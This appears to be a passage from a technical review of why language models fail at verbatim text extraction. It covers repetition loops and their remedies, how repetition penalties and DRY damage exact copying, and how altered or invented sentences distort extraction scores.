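Attention heads are components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it, which helps the model copy a passage. Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute the rising probability of repetition to the same heads. If that is right, it will be hard to suppress looping without harming copying, because both rely on the same mechanism.

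Uncertainty may determine when repetition begins. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) compared open models from the same families that differed in size, amount of training and instruction tuning. As uncertainty grew within a single output, models moved from correct answers to invented ones, then to degenerate text and finally to repetition. More capable models tended to invent answers where weaker ones repeated themselves. Random sampling reduced repetition but increased invention, which is harder to detect.

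This account partly fits extraction. The passage determines each sentence's wording, but the model still has to decide which sentence comes next and whether the list is complete. If it has copied every claim and does not produce the end-of-sequence token, it can only continue the list by adding a sentence that is not a claim, inventing a claim or repeating one.

### Entity lists that never end

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, tested repetition on an extraction task. They wrote 300 prompts, averaging 3,853 tokens, for extracting the people, organisations, places and events in long news texts. The output had to be JSON, with each name changed to the title of its Wikipedia article. They ran two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, with greedy decoding and an output limit of 2,500 tokens.

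Both models looped on all 300 prompts. A run counted as a loop if it came within 20 tokens of the limit, no more than 20% of its tokens were distinct, and the text compressed to 12% of its length or less. The researchers designed the prompts to cause loops, so the 100% rate doesn't show how often ordinary extraction fails.

One output follows the order that Ivgi and colleagues describe. Given a news broadcast about a Chinese balloon over the United States, the model first named the Pentagon and the State Department, which were relevant, then the Coast Guard, the Department of Agriculture and a series of other agencies. Finally, it wrote "U.S. Air Force Academy" again and again. Most of these agencies don't appear in the excerpt printed in the paper, though some may appear in the text it left out.

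Xu and colleagues attribute such loops to attention heads that stay fixed on the last few repeated lines. Their remedy, LoopGuard, monitors the most recent 256 tokens. When it detects persistent repetition, it deletes the repeated lines from the cache that holds the model's internal representation of earlier text. With LoopGuard, the loop rate fell to 1.3% for Qwen and 1.7% for Llama, and the average output shrank from about 2,500 tokens to fewer than 1,400. Deleting the repeated lines usually ended the loop, which supports their explanation.

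LoopGuard is less clearly suited to exact copying. After an intervention, the cache holds at most 1,024 tokens: the first 32, a thin sample of the older text and some recent tokens. With a prompt of 3,853 tokens, most of the source is gone. The loop tests measured repetition and length, not whether the extracted names were correct. On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored an F1 of 53.6, against 50.5 for the full cache, but a model can answer a question without having every word of a sentence available.

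The constellation study changed the model instead of its cache. Lazaridis and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity raised the probability of the repeated token. In Gemma 4 E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 cases of looping or list collapse in 128 runs. However, they had used those same runs to choose the edit. In 96 runs with new random seeds and different prompts, such cases fell only from 6 to 4, while outputs that ended naturally dropped from 90 to 81.

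A version that also amplified a second neuron produced 1 case of repetition instead of 6 in the new runs, but the share of required items that the model listed fell from about 80% to 70%. In extraction, the loss of required items would outweigh the reduction in repetition.

The study also found little sign of a fixed "loop neuron". In two of the four Gemma models, the researchers ranked neurons separately for different loops on the same prompt. On average, the top hundred overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. The models wrote their lists from memory, not from a supplied text, so the study is indirect evidence about extraction. Some of the larger models' failures also looked like a lack of knowledge, which no edit can fix. With more room to write, these models kept correcting the same uncertain episode title of a television series for thousands of tokens.

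### Training against repetition

Training can discourage loops without changing how the model chooses tokens in use. Stolzenburg, Golde and colleagues (2026), in *news-crawler-LM*, fine-tuned a small model to extract the text of news articles from raw web pages. They added a contrastive loss, which pushes the internal vectors of different input tokens apart, on the theory that very similar vectors encourage repetition. With their settings, the loss for two tokens $i$ and $j$ simplifies to

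$$f(i, j) = \max(0,\; s_{ij} - 0.5)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A pair adds to the loss only if its similarity exceeds 0.5.

The share of outputs with little repetition of five-token sequences was 76.7% for news-crawler-LM, compared with 7.8% for ReaderLM-v2, the model it was trained from. Ordinary fine-tuning of a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 66.7% on the same data, so fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the improvement. The remaining ten points could come from the contrastive loss or from the different starting model.

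Less repetition did not make the output more usable in every format. Only 53% of news-crawler-LM's JSON was valid, compared with 64% for the fine-tuned Qwen model. Adding the contrastive loss to Qwen brought its plain text closer to the reference but moved its JSON further away.

Cardoso and colleagues used looping outputs as examples of what not to do. Their task was to transcribe scanned documents in Brazilian Portuguese, which resembles extraction in that the output should match the source exactly. They first fine-tuned five models on correct transcriptions. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

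$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

In this loss, $\pi$ is the probability of an answer under the current model, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The researchers built 49,170 pairs, using looping outputs as the rejected answers wherever possible. Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model only what to write, whereas this stage also lowers the relative probability of a whole looping answer.

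They measured degeneration on 496 pages, counting an output if it reached the token limit and contained repeated text.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| gemma-3-4b | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

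DPO reduced the rate for every model, but many of the differences amount to only a few pages. For olmOCR, the three figures correspond to 7, 5 and 2 pages. Another table in the paper gives olmOCR's final rate as 0.60%, which would be 3 pages. The Gemma result is much more reliable because the number of looping pages fell from 80 to 20 between the last two stages.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped more after fine-tuning, and DPO did not bring it back to its original rate. Its transcription score also fell from 0.819 to 0.793 after DPO. For the other four models, DPO reduced repetition and either barely changed the score or improved it slightly.

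The finished models still tended to over-generate by repeating parts of a page's header, footer or margins in the field for the main text. The team added software that compares the fields and removes exact matches, which solved more than 80% of the cases. The degeneration rate doesn't include these short duplicates because they don't reach the token limit.

Preference training also depends on having enough examples. Lazaridis and colleagues tried a related method that trains on choices made at the point where a loop begins. With 20,000 pairs, it reduced Qwen3.5-4B's looping outputs from 181 in 400 to none, although 113 of those 181 still ran to the token limit without visible repetition. With only 2,080 pairs, it gave Gemma 4 E4B no net improvement. Training for too long on the larger set brought some loops back and sharply lowered six of seven scores on general tests.

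### What a repetition penalty does to a copied sentence

Retraining takes time, so many developers first try a repetition penalty. It lowers the score $u_w$ of every token $w$ that has already appeared, using a setting $\theta$ greater than 1:

$$u'_w = \begin{cases} u_w / \theta & \text{if } u_w > 0 \\ \theta\, u_w & \text{if } u_w \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model has copied "Cars make the street too" from the Larkford passage, and it gives the source word "dangerous" a score of 5.0 and the synonym "risky" a score of 4.5. Without a penalty, greedy decoding chooses "dangerous". With $\theta = 1.2$, the score of "dangerous" falls to 5.0/1.2, or 4.17. "Risky" keeps its 4.5 because it does not occur in the passage, so greedy decoding chooses it and produces line C of the faulty answer.

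The calculation assumes that the penalty counts words in the prompt. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, it does so by default for decoder-only models, which include most chatbots and process the prompt and answer as one sequence. A penalty that counted only the output would not affect "dangerous" here, but it would still penalise any name or common word that the model had used in an earlier extracted sentence.

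The effect of a given $\theta$ also varies between models, so a setting that is safe for one may damage copying in another. As Chen and Wang point out, the strength of the penalty depends on where a model's scores lie relative to zero, even though adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If all the scores in the example were 4.5 lower, "dangerous" would have 0.5 and "risky" would have 0. The penalty would reduce 0.5 to 0.42, and "dangerous" would still have the higher score.

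Lazaridis and colleagues saw similar damage in code. With a penalty of 1.30, Gemma 4 E4B replaced the Rust command "writeln!" with "writable!", which does not exist, because it had already used the correct command. In 22 of 30 runs of one programming prompt, the code degraded until it reached the length limit. The model also changed the stock phrase "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases and did not harm the code, but Lazaridis and colleagues used only one programming prompt to test this.

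Weak penalties also often fail to end a loop. In the Larkford example, a reduction of 0.83 was enough to replace a source word with a close synonym. If a loop's next token has log-odds of 6, the reduction must exceed 6 before the model is more likely to leave the loop than to continue it. A penalty can therefore change copied words while still being far too weak to stop a loop. Chen and Wang tested eleven models using top-p sampling and subtracted 1 from the score of every token already used. In ten of the models, at least 77% of the repeated texts stayed locked in a loop.

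A frequency penalty grows with the number of times a token has appeared, so if it counts the whole context, it eventually becomes large enough to break a loop. But it also grows for the words and punctuation that every entry in a list needs. When Chen and Wang applied a small frequency penalty to Llama-3.1-8B, few loops reached the limit, but the average share of requested items that the model produced fell from 66% to 43%.

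An n-gram ban is stricter still, because it forbids any sequence of $n$ tokens that has already occurred. According to the Transformers documentation, this includes sequences in the prompt for decoder-only models. With $n = 4$, a model that has copied "The closure would" cannot write "ruin". It can't copy more than three tokens in a row from the passage, so it can't extract whole sentences verbatim. A ban that counted only the output would allow the first copy of each sentence and block a second, but it would also stop the model from writing a long name in two different sentences.

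### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", tries to avoid these side effects by penalising repeated sequences instead of repeated words. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe the method, which several popular programs for running open models include. For each candidate token, the software finds the longest earlier sequence that matches the end of the current text and that the candidate would continue. If this match has a length $n$ of at least $L$, the software changes the candidate's score to

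$$u'_w = u_w - \lambda\, b^{\,n-L}$$

DRY's usual settings are $\lambda = 0.8$, $b = 1.75$ and $L = 2$. The penalty is small for a short match but grows exponentially with the match's length. Across three models and 16,566 outputs, DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended an earlier sequence of four or more tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. On a set of maths problems, it lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score only from 92.1% to 92.0%, while an ordinary repetition penalty lowered it to 88.4% and a ban on repeated n-grams to 81.2%.

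DRY is a problem for extraction because a correct copy is a repeated sequence. Suppose the model is copying sentence 2, each word is one token, and the passage lies within the range that DRY searches.

| Next word of the copy | Matching words before it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| closure | 1 | 0 |
| would | 2 | 0.8 |
| ruin | 3 | 1.4 |
| the | 4 | 2.5 |
| shops | 5 | 4.3 |
| that | 6 | 7.5 |
| depend | 7 | 13.1 |

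If the model originally gave "that" a probability of 0.999 and DRY did not penalise the alternatives, the probability would fall to about 0.36. For "depend", it would fall to about 0.002. The model would probably depart from the source before the end of the sentence.

Weidmann and colleagues included prompts that asked for exact copies, and they treat the drop in tokens that extended earlier sequences as a point in DRY's favour. But a perfect copy consists almost entirely of such tokens, so the drop could mean that the model had stopped copying. Chen and Wang tested whether models made complete copies by asking them to repeat a supplied sentence, paragraph or other text a set number of times. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 95% of runs with its normal settings and 10% with DRY. For Qwen3-4B, success fell from 91% to 12%. These tasks required several copies, so a single extraction might suffer less,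 but even one copy repeats text from the prompt, which DRY could still penalise.

The two teams also disagree about reasoning. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. The other team found no loss with a 70-billion-parameter model. Chen and Wang tested much smaller models, which may explain part of the difference.

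DRY can also miss real loops. To protect formatting, its matches stop at "sequence breakers", which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. If a loop has only short runs of text between breakers, the match length resets at each breaker and the penalty never becomes large. Chen and Wang inserted colons into repeated sentences at different intervals. When the longest run without a breaker was 6 tokens, 61% of the loops that top-p had locked stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% when it was 8 tokens. They also let six models write freely with DRY on, and none of the 199 loops they found had a run longer than 7 tokens.

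JSON is full of quotation marks and colons, so the penalty stays small when a model repeats entries in a list of short names. The record for "U.S. Air Force Academy" in the LoopGuard example could repeat many times without a large penalty. But a long sentence copied correctly from the source has few breakers and would receive a severe penalty. Removing the breakers eliminated the loops in Chen and Wang's tests, but also reduced the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% for Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% for Llama-3.1-8B.

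Their alternative counts how often the same continuation has already occurred. It looks for earlier places where the same 24 tokens came before the same next token, ignoring breakers, and applies a penalty from the second such place onwards:

$$u'_w = u_w - 0.8 \cdot 3^{\,c-2} \quad \text{if } c \ge 2$$

Here $c$ is the number of earlier occurrences. This rule suits extraction better than DRY's because a sentence that occurs once in the passage has $c = 1$ when the model first copies it, which incurs no penalty. The penalty is 0.8 on the second copy, 2.4 on the third and 7.2 on the fourth.

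When the count replaced DRY's length rule, 1 of 1,800 structured outputs looped to the limit, and accuracy on maths problems returned to normal. In a stricter test of repeated copying, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 76 of 160 runs with the count, 29 with DRY and 126 with neither. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 62, 17 and 120 of 160 runs, respectively. The remaining loss occurs partly because the tasks ask for several copies, such as five, and the rule discourages more than one. Extraction would run into the same difficulty with a source that repeats a long clause many times, because the count cannot distinguish a loop from a faithful copy of a repetitive text.

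## Sentences the source does not contain

Software can find repeated sentences by comparing lines within the output. Finding an altered sentence requires comparing the output with the source, because the altered version often reads just as well. The faulty Larkford answer contained an altered sentence (line C) and an invented one (line D). Researchers disagree about how to count such lines, and some classify a line as invented when others accept it as a correct quotation.

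### From a formatting change to an invented sentence

| Departure | Output for the Larkford passage |
|---|---|
| None (verbatim) | The closure would ruin the shops that depend on passing trade. |
| Formatting difference | the closure would ruin the shops that depend on passing trade |
| Marked omission | Cars make the street … dangerous for children walking to school. |
| Small word change | Cars make the street too risky for children walking to school. |
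| Stitched sentence | The closure would ruin the shops that depend on passing trade and make the street too dangerous for children. |
| Paraphrase | Shops that rely on passing customers would not survive. |
| Invention | Residents of nearby streets would face heavier traffic. |

The scale measures distance from the source's wording, but that distance is a poor guide to harm. Every word of the stitched sentence occurs in the passage, yet it attributes to the closure a danger that sentence 5 attributes to cars. The paraphrase shares few words with sentence 2 but keeps its meaning. Stitching also occurs in practice. GPT-5, for example, joined sentences that were not adjacent in the source.

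Summarisation researchers call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. The stitched sentence is intrinsic and the invented one is extrinsic. A small word change may be neither, as with "risky", or intrinsic, as when a model changed a debater's "what we do best" to "what we did best".

A faithful paraphrase is not a hallucination in either sense, since a summary is supposed to reword its source, but it still fails as an extraction.

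### Wording, meaning and choice

An extracted sentence can differ from the source's wording, change its meaning or come from the wrong place in the text, and any one of these errors can occur without the others. Most of the sources in this table are invented variants of the Larkford sentences, and the task is again to extract claims.

| Case | Source | Output | Verbatim? | Same meaning? | Right sentence? |
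|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling | Cars make the street too dangerus. | Cars make the street too dangerous. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changed letter case | The closure would ruin the shops. | the closure would ruin the shops. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dropped "not" | The council should not close the street. | The council should close the street. | No | No | Yes |
| Misleading cut | Nobody believes that cars make the street dangerous. | cars make the street dangerous | Yes | No | Yes, but only part of it |
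| Wrong choice | About 4,000 vehicles use the street on a weekday. | About 4,000 vehicles use the street on a weekday. | Yes | Yes | No |
| True statement from elsewhere | None | Traffic noise can disturb sleep. | No | Nothing to compare | No |

Whether a corrected spelling counts as an error depends on the use. Someone compiling arguments about Mill Street may welcome it, but a lawyer quoting a witness statement needs the original. Letter case rarely matters at the start of a sentence, but it can in genetics, where researchers write a human gene as PMP22 and its mouse counterpart as Pmp22.

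An extracted sentence can be very similar to the source and mean the opposite. If a model drops "not" from a 40-character sentence, the Ratcliff/Obershelp score, which Pelgrom and Grahn used on receipts, is 2 × 36/76, or about 95%. A rule that accepts anything above 90% would accept the altered sentence. A quotation cut so that it misleads is even harder to catch, because a search for exact text will find it in the source.

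The statement about traffic noise is an extraction error because it attributes to the Larkford passage an argument the passage doesn't contain. A fact-checker who compared the statement with the outside world would approve it, because it is true.

### How a fluent word beats the source word

When a model copies a sentence, the next source token competes with every other token in the vocabulary. As a simplification, suppose that the source token's score gets a bonus $c$ for being next in the passage, while some alternative has an advantage $f$ because it is more usual in that position. Then

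$$\frac{P(\text{source token})}{P(\text{alternative})} = e^{\,c-f}$$

With $c = 6$ and $f = 2$, the source token is about 55 times as probable as the alternative. If the source word is misspelled, the correct spelling may have a much larger advantage $f$. At $f = 7$, the ratio falls to 0.37, and greedy decoding corrects the spelling every time. A repetition penalty that favours synonyms effectively reduces $c$. Experiments show that the two influences compete in real networks, although the networks don't separate them as cleanly as this model does.

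*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the most direct test, which came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Each prompt told the model to repeat its input, gave examples, and ended with a sentence that contained something odd, such as "prios" for "priors". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two words. Across 7,344 such examples, small models usually gave the higher probability to the word in the source, and larger models did so less often. The trend was stronger in two families of models trained to follow instructions. One hypothesis in the paper is that larger models have stronger expectations about grammatical text, which are harder to override.

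Other experiments suggest this may not always hold. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that, with one demonstration in the prompt, performance on every contest task either stayed flat as models grew or recovered at the largest sizes. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), every model tested got better at repeating odd sentences when it reasoned for longer. That experiment varied the amount of reasoning, not model size, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2023 result.

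Models also make text more conventional when they extract it. *Investigating large language models for their competence in extracting grammatically sound sentences* (2024) examined what models added when they extracted sentences from transcripts of spoken Polish. The models corrected typos, restored the missing word "days" in "two working days", and changed a verb from the feminine to the masculine form. The task required grammatical sentences, which encourages some tidying, but a model also invented content. When one speaker broke off after "I understand that…", it completed the sentence with a remark about paying by card.

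Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, studied models that transcribe images of text. They scrambled the letters inside some words and checked whether the models restored the normal spelling, for example by writing "problem" where the page had "prbolem". olmOCR-2-7B, which its developers had fine-tuned for transcription, restored the normal spelling in 59% of its errors on scrambled words, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in none of its errors on them.

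In a separate test on single words, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 4.9% of scrambled words but none of the words whose letters had all been replaced at random. This result fits the account above, because a random string has no obvious correct spelling for the model to write instead. The rates are weak evidence about text extraction, because a model can misread an image but receives the exact tokens of a text.

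Models can also draw on stored knowledge instead of the source. The small models in *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) almost always followed a false statement in an authoritative context, but when the context was vague they often recalled the fact they had learned instead. The researchers could induce copying more easily than recall by altering the models' internal activity. This is encouraging for extraction, although financial models sometimes insert memorised figures.

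### How a copy loses its place

A model also has to keep track of where it is in the source. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One is based on position: to write the $k$-th output token, the model finds the $k$-th source token. If the source has $n$ tokens, and $b$ tokens separate it from the copy, each source token lies $n + b$ places before its copy. This distance changes with the length of the source, but the usual way of encoding positions in language models favours fixed distances. In extraction, the distance also changes whenever the model skips a sentence.

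A context-based method works like an induction head, finding the last few tokens of the output in the source and copying what follows. This fails when the same words occur in several places. Suppose a model has written "Cars make the street" and searches the source for the last two words. The Larkford passage contains "the street" three times, followed once each by "on", "too" and a full stop. If the model searches for the last three words instead, it finds "make the street" only once, followed by "too".

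Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models mix the two methods. They tested this with long strings of two symbols that contained many repeated patterns. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on many strings well within the models' length limits, and accuracy fell as the strings became longer or more repetitive. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) gives extreme cases in which Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 identical characters. One output was too long, another was too short, and a third was empty.

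Language models copy ordinary prose much more easily than text without meaning. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found that Llama and Qwen models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly. The models made errors on randomised pseudo-Latin paragraphs of about 500 tokens, where meaning could not help them find their place. Nearly every error began at a token that appeared more than once in the paragraph, with different tokens after it.

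None of these studies traced a sentence extractor's errors to the same cause, so the link to extraction is an inference. If it is correct, errors should be more likely in contracts with recurring clauses and tables with similar rows than in news articles. It would also explain some stitched sentences, because when a phrase occurs in two sentences, the model can start copying one and finish with the other.

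One wrong token can lead to more, because each prediction depends on the text already written. After "Cars make the street too risky", the words "for children" still fit, so the model can return to sentence 5. After "Cars endanger", the rest of the sentence would be ungrammatical, so a fluent continuation would need further changes, such as "Cars endanger children who walk to school". Veitsman and colleagues saw some inserted words lead to long runs of errors from which the model never returned to the source.

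Lee and colleagues found that scrambling about 5% of a page's characters raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words from 0.40% to 2.93%. Their experiment changed the input as well as the output, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the model's own earlier mistakes.

### GPT-3.5 and the gene PMP22

*Lesser the Shots, Higher the Hallucinations* (Kodikara and Verspoor, 2024) was an early attempt to count these failures. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long outdated, to extract genes, mutations, diseases and the relations between them from three collections of biomedical texts. Software matched the first mention of a name in the output to its first occurrence in the text, the second to the second, and so on. It then classed each unmatched item as fabricated if it contained something that did not occur in the text, and as over-generated otherwise.

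One text mentioned the gene PMP22 seven times, and the model returned 34 additional mentions. The paper's sample prompt requires the number of entries to match the number of mentions.

Kodikara and Verspoor tried prompts with 0, 1, 5 and 10 worked examples and found fewer fabricated and over-generated items as the number of examples increased, partly because the examples taught the model the output format. Given a Spanish prompt with no examples, the model often returned character positions instead of names, such as "0-29" for a disease at positions 11 to 59. However, the prompt without examples performed best on the collection that tested only relations between genes and diseases.

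The fabricated group ranges from trivial to serious departures from the source text. "Carcinomas basocelulares" differs from the text only in its capital letter, while "dipeptidyl peptidase-4 inhibitor" for "dipeptidyl peptidase IV" replaces an enzyme with a drug that blocks it. Because the count combines both kinds, readers can't tell from it how often the model returned something misleading.

### Exact quotations that leave out the evidence

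The best current models can quote almost perfectly. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 synthetic questions and the same sections of four clinical guidelines. They told each model to support every clinical claim with a short verbatim quotation from a named section. Software accepted a quotation if it matched the source exactly, differed only in formatting, or used an ellipsis in place of omitted words.

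| Model | Quotations | Exact | Formatting differs | Ellipsis | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 713 | 61.7% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 78.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8% | 23.9% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 450 | 55.8% | 3.1% | 7.3% | 66.2% |

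The eight models not in the table all reached at least 94.5%. The weak results came from three small models. A search for exact text would reject more than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, while the more lenient scoring rule rejects 31%. A genuine sentence also fails if the model cites the wrong section for it, so not every rejected quotation is invented.

Accurately copied quotations did not always fully support the claims they were attached to. Claude Opus 5 attached an accepted quotation to 98.0% of its 658 claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In two repeat runs, this share was 43.4% and 43.2%. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 75.6% of its claims in the main run. A language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81).

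Most of Claude Opus 5's failures were quotations that left out part of the evidence for a claim. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. Of the 645 claims with an accepted quotation, 399 were partly supported by it, 2 were unsupported, and none were contradicted. When another model searched the same guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. The evidence was usually in those sections, but Claude Opus 5 had quoted too little of it. Its long sentences partly explain why it did worse than GPT-5.4, though it also did worse on claims of similar length.

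### Paraphrased and invented excerpts

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) classified excerpts that did not match their source, which Zhang and colleagues did not do with their rejected quotations. Six models answered 67 veterinary questions with excerpts from research articles. Software searched for each excerpt in its source, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified the unmatched ones as formatting differences, faithful paraphrases or inventions. An excerpt counted as invented even if only part of it was. The shares below are calculated from the cumulative percentages in the paper.

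| Model | Exact | Formatting or ellipsis | Paraphrased | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.6% | 7.0% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 87.3% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.7% | 15.8% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.0% | 14.0% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 49.7% | 12.4% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

For five of the six models, most departures from the source were harmless formatting differences or ellipses. GPT-5.4 copied a smaller share of excerpts exactly than Qwen3.5 did, mainly because it often shortened them with an ellipsis, but it invented less. The exception was Mistral Small 4, which invented at least part of about one excerpt in seven.

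The smallest differences in the last two columns mean little. The classifier agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 excerpts, and only 19 of those were inventions. It also judged excerpts that Gemini 3.1 Pro itself had written. However, its errors are unlikely to explain the gap between Mistral Small 4 and the other models.

### Why the same model can look careful or careless

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, concluded that text from outside the source was not a significant concern. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a search query, a Wikipedia article and six worked examples, and had it extract the relevant passages. In 13,036 of 14,574 cases (89%), fewer than 100 characters of the output did not appear in the article, and in 10,222 cases (70%), fewer than 10 did not.

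Yet GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest rate of accepted quotations of the fourteen models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The unit of measurement probably explains much of the contrast. If a model changes one word in a 500-character extract, about 99% of the characters still match, but the extract is no longer verbatim. The worked examples and the different task may also have helped.

Saha and colleagues matched outputs to articles by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. This suits their purpose of finding the part of the article that the model had selected. It has a serious weakness as a test of faithfulness, because a model that drops "not" adds no characters, so the output still matches completely. The stitched Larkford sentence also matches completely. Its two halves come from sentences 2 and 5,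 and the "and" between them can be matched to one in sentence 4.

For this task, choosing the right text was a bigger problem than copying it. With one set of examples, GPT-4.1-mini's average precision on the 2009 articles was 0.62, so on average about 38% of what it returned was text that human assessors had not marked as relevant. With another set of examples, Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller model in the study, returned more than half of the article in 81% of cases, which gave it a recall of 0.71 but a precision of only 0.52.

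### What carries over to fine-tuned extractors

All four of these counts come from general models that were prompted, not fine-tuned for extraction. The same causes apply to fine-tuned generative models, because they still choose each token from their whole vocabulary. Wording, meaning and choice therefore still need to be checked separately. The percentages don't carry over, since training on exact copies could make a model copy more accurately, while training on answers that someone had tidied could teach it to change the wording of what it extracts.

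*GRACE* (2026) offers a more direct comparison between CLeAR-4B, a small model fine-tuned to answer questions about Canadian law, and Qwen3-4B. With the statute in the prompt, CLeAR-4B produced 1.8 quotations per answer and Qwen3-4B produced 0.3, but similar shares of the two models' quotations were verbatim.

When the researchers withheld the statute, both models still produced quotations, and many more of them could not be traced to the law. The same could happen in extraction if a document exceeds the input limit and software cuts off the end without warning. A model that has learned to return quotations may then invent sentences for the missing part.

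## Why these outputs make scores unreliable

A scoring program has to turn the model's text into a set of extracted items before it can calculate precision or recall. Most programs do this in four steps, and unrequested text, repetition and altered sentences interfere with every step.

| Step | What the program does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Separates the answer from any other text | A justification becomes an extra item, or truncated JSON yields no items at all |
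| Alignment | Finds each item's place in the source | An altered sentence has no exact counterpart, and a repeated phrase has several |
| Matching | Decides which items are correct | Two copies compete for one reference sentence, or one changed word turns a correct choice into an error |
| Averaging | Combines the results for the whole test set | Unreadable outputs count as zero or disappear |

The parser alone can change a score. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual multiple-choice test, first used a strict parser that gave zero to any response without the chosen letter inside answer tags. After examining the models' responses, the researchers added a lenient parser that also accepts a bare letter or a phrase such as "the answer is B". They publish the share of responses that each stage of the lenient parser caught, which shows how far each model departed from the requested format.

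Matching outputs to the source text was already a problem in extraction research well before most extractors were chatbots. *The Devil is in the Details* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied event extraction, which finds the words that report an event and the people or things involved. If a generative model returns "Twitter" twice and the text mentions Twitter in several places, the output doesn't show which mentions the answers refer to, so the scoring rules have to assign them. The rules also have to cover whether "as Chief Executive of" is correct when the reference is "Chief Executive". Peng and colleagues converted the outputs of five systems to a common format and scored them again. F1 for the people and things involved changed by between −2.6 and +2.3 points, although the systems had produced nothing new.

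### One answer, three scores

The faulty Larkford answer contains sentence 2 twice (lines A and B), sentence 5 with a word changed (line C), an invented sentence (line D) and an added remark (line E). The reference contains sentences 2, 5 and 7.

| Scoring rule | Lines counted | Correct lines | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, every line counted | A, B, C, D, E | A | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
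| Exact match, after dropping duplicates and lines absent from the source | A | A | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The same clean-up, but with near matches accepted | A, C | A, C | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Each rule suits some purpose. If a program will store all five lines in a database, 0.25 describes the result fairly. If software will first remove the duplicates and invented content, 0.50 is fairer. Someone collecting the arguments about Mill Street who doesn't care about the exact words might prefer 0.80. But if a paper reports only "F1", readers can't tell which rule was used.

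The clean-up also hides how much a model invents. If the model had invented twenty sentences instead of one, its F1 after the clean-up would still be 0.50 or 0.80, because the software deletes the invented sentences before calculating precision. With exact matching and every line counted, F1 would fall from 0.25 to 0.07.

Very different combinations of precision and recall can give the same F1. If the scorer accepts near matches but counts every line, precision is 2/5, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.50. Exact matching after the clean-up also gives 0.50, but with perfect precision and only one claim found.

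Duplicates cause a more basic error if the program only checks whether each line appears in the reference. Lines A and B would both count as correct, giving a recall of 0.67 (two correct lines divided by three reference sentences), although the model copied only one claim correctly. Four copies of sentence 2 would give a recall of 1.33.

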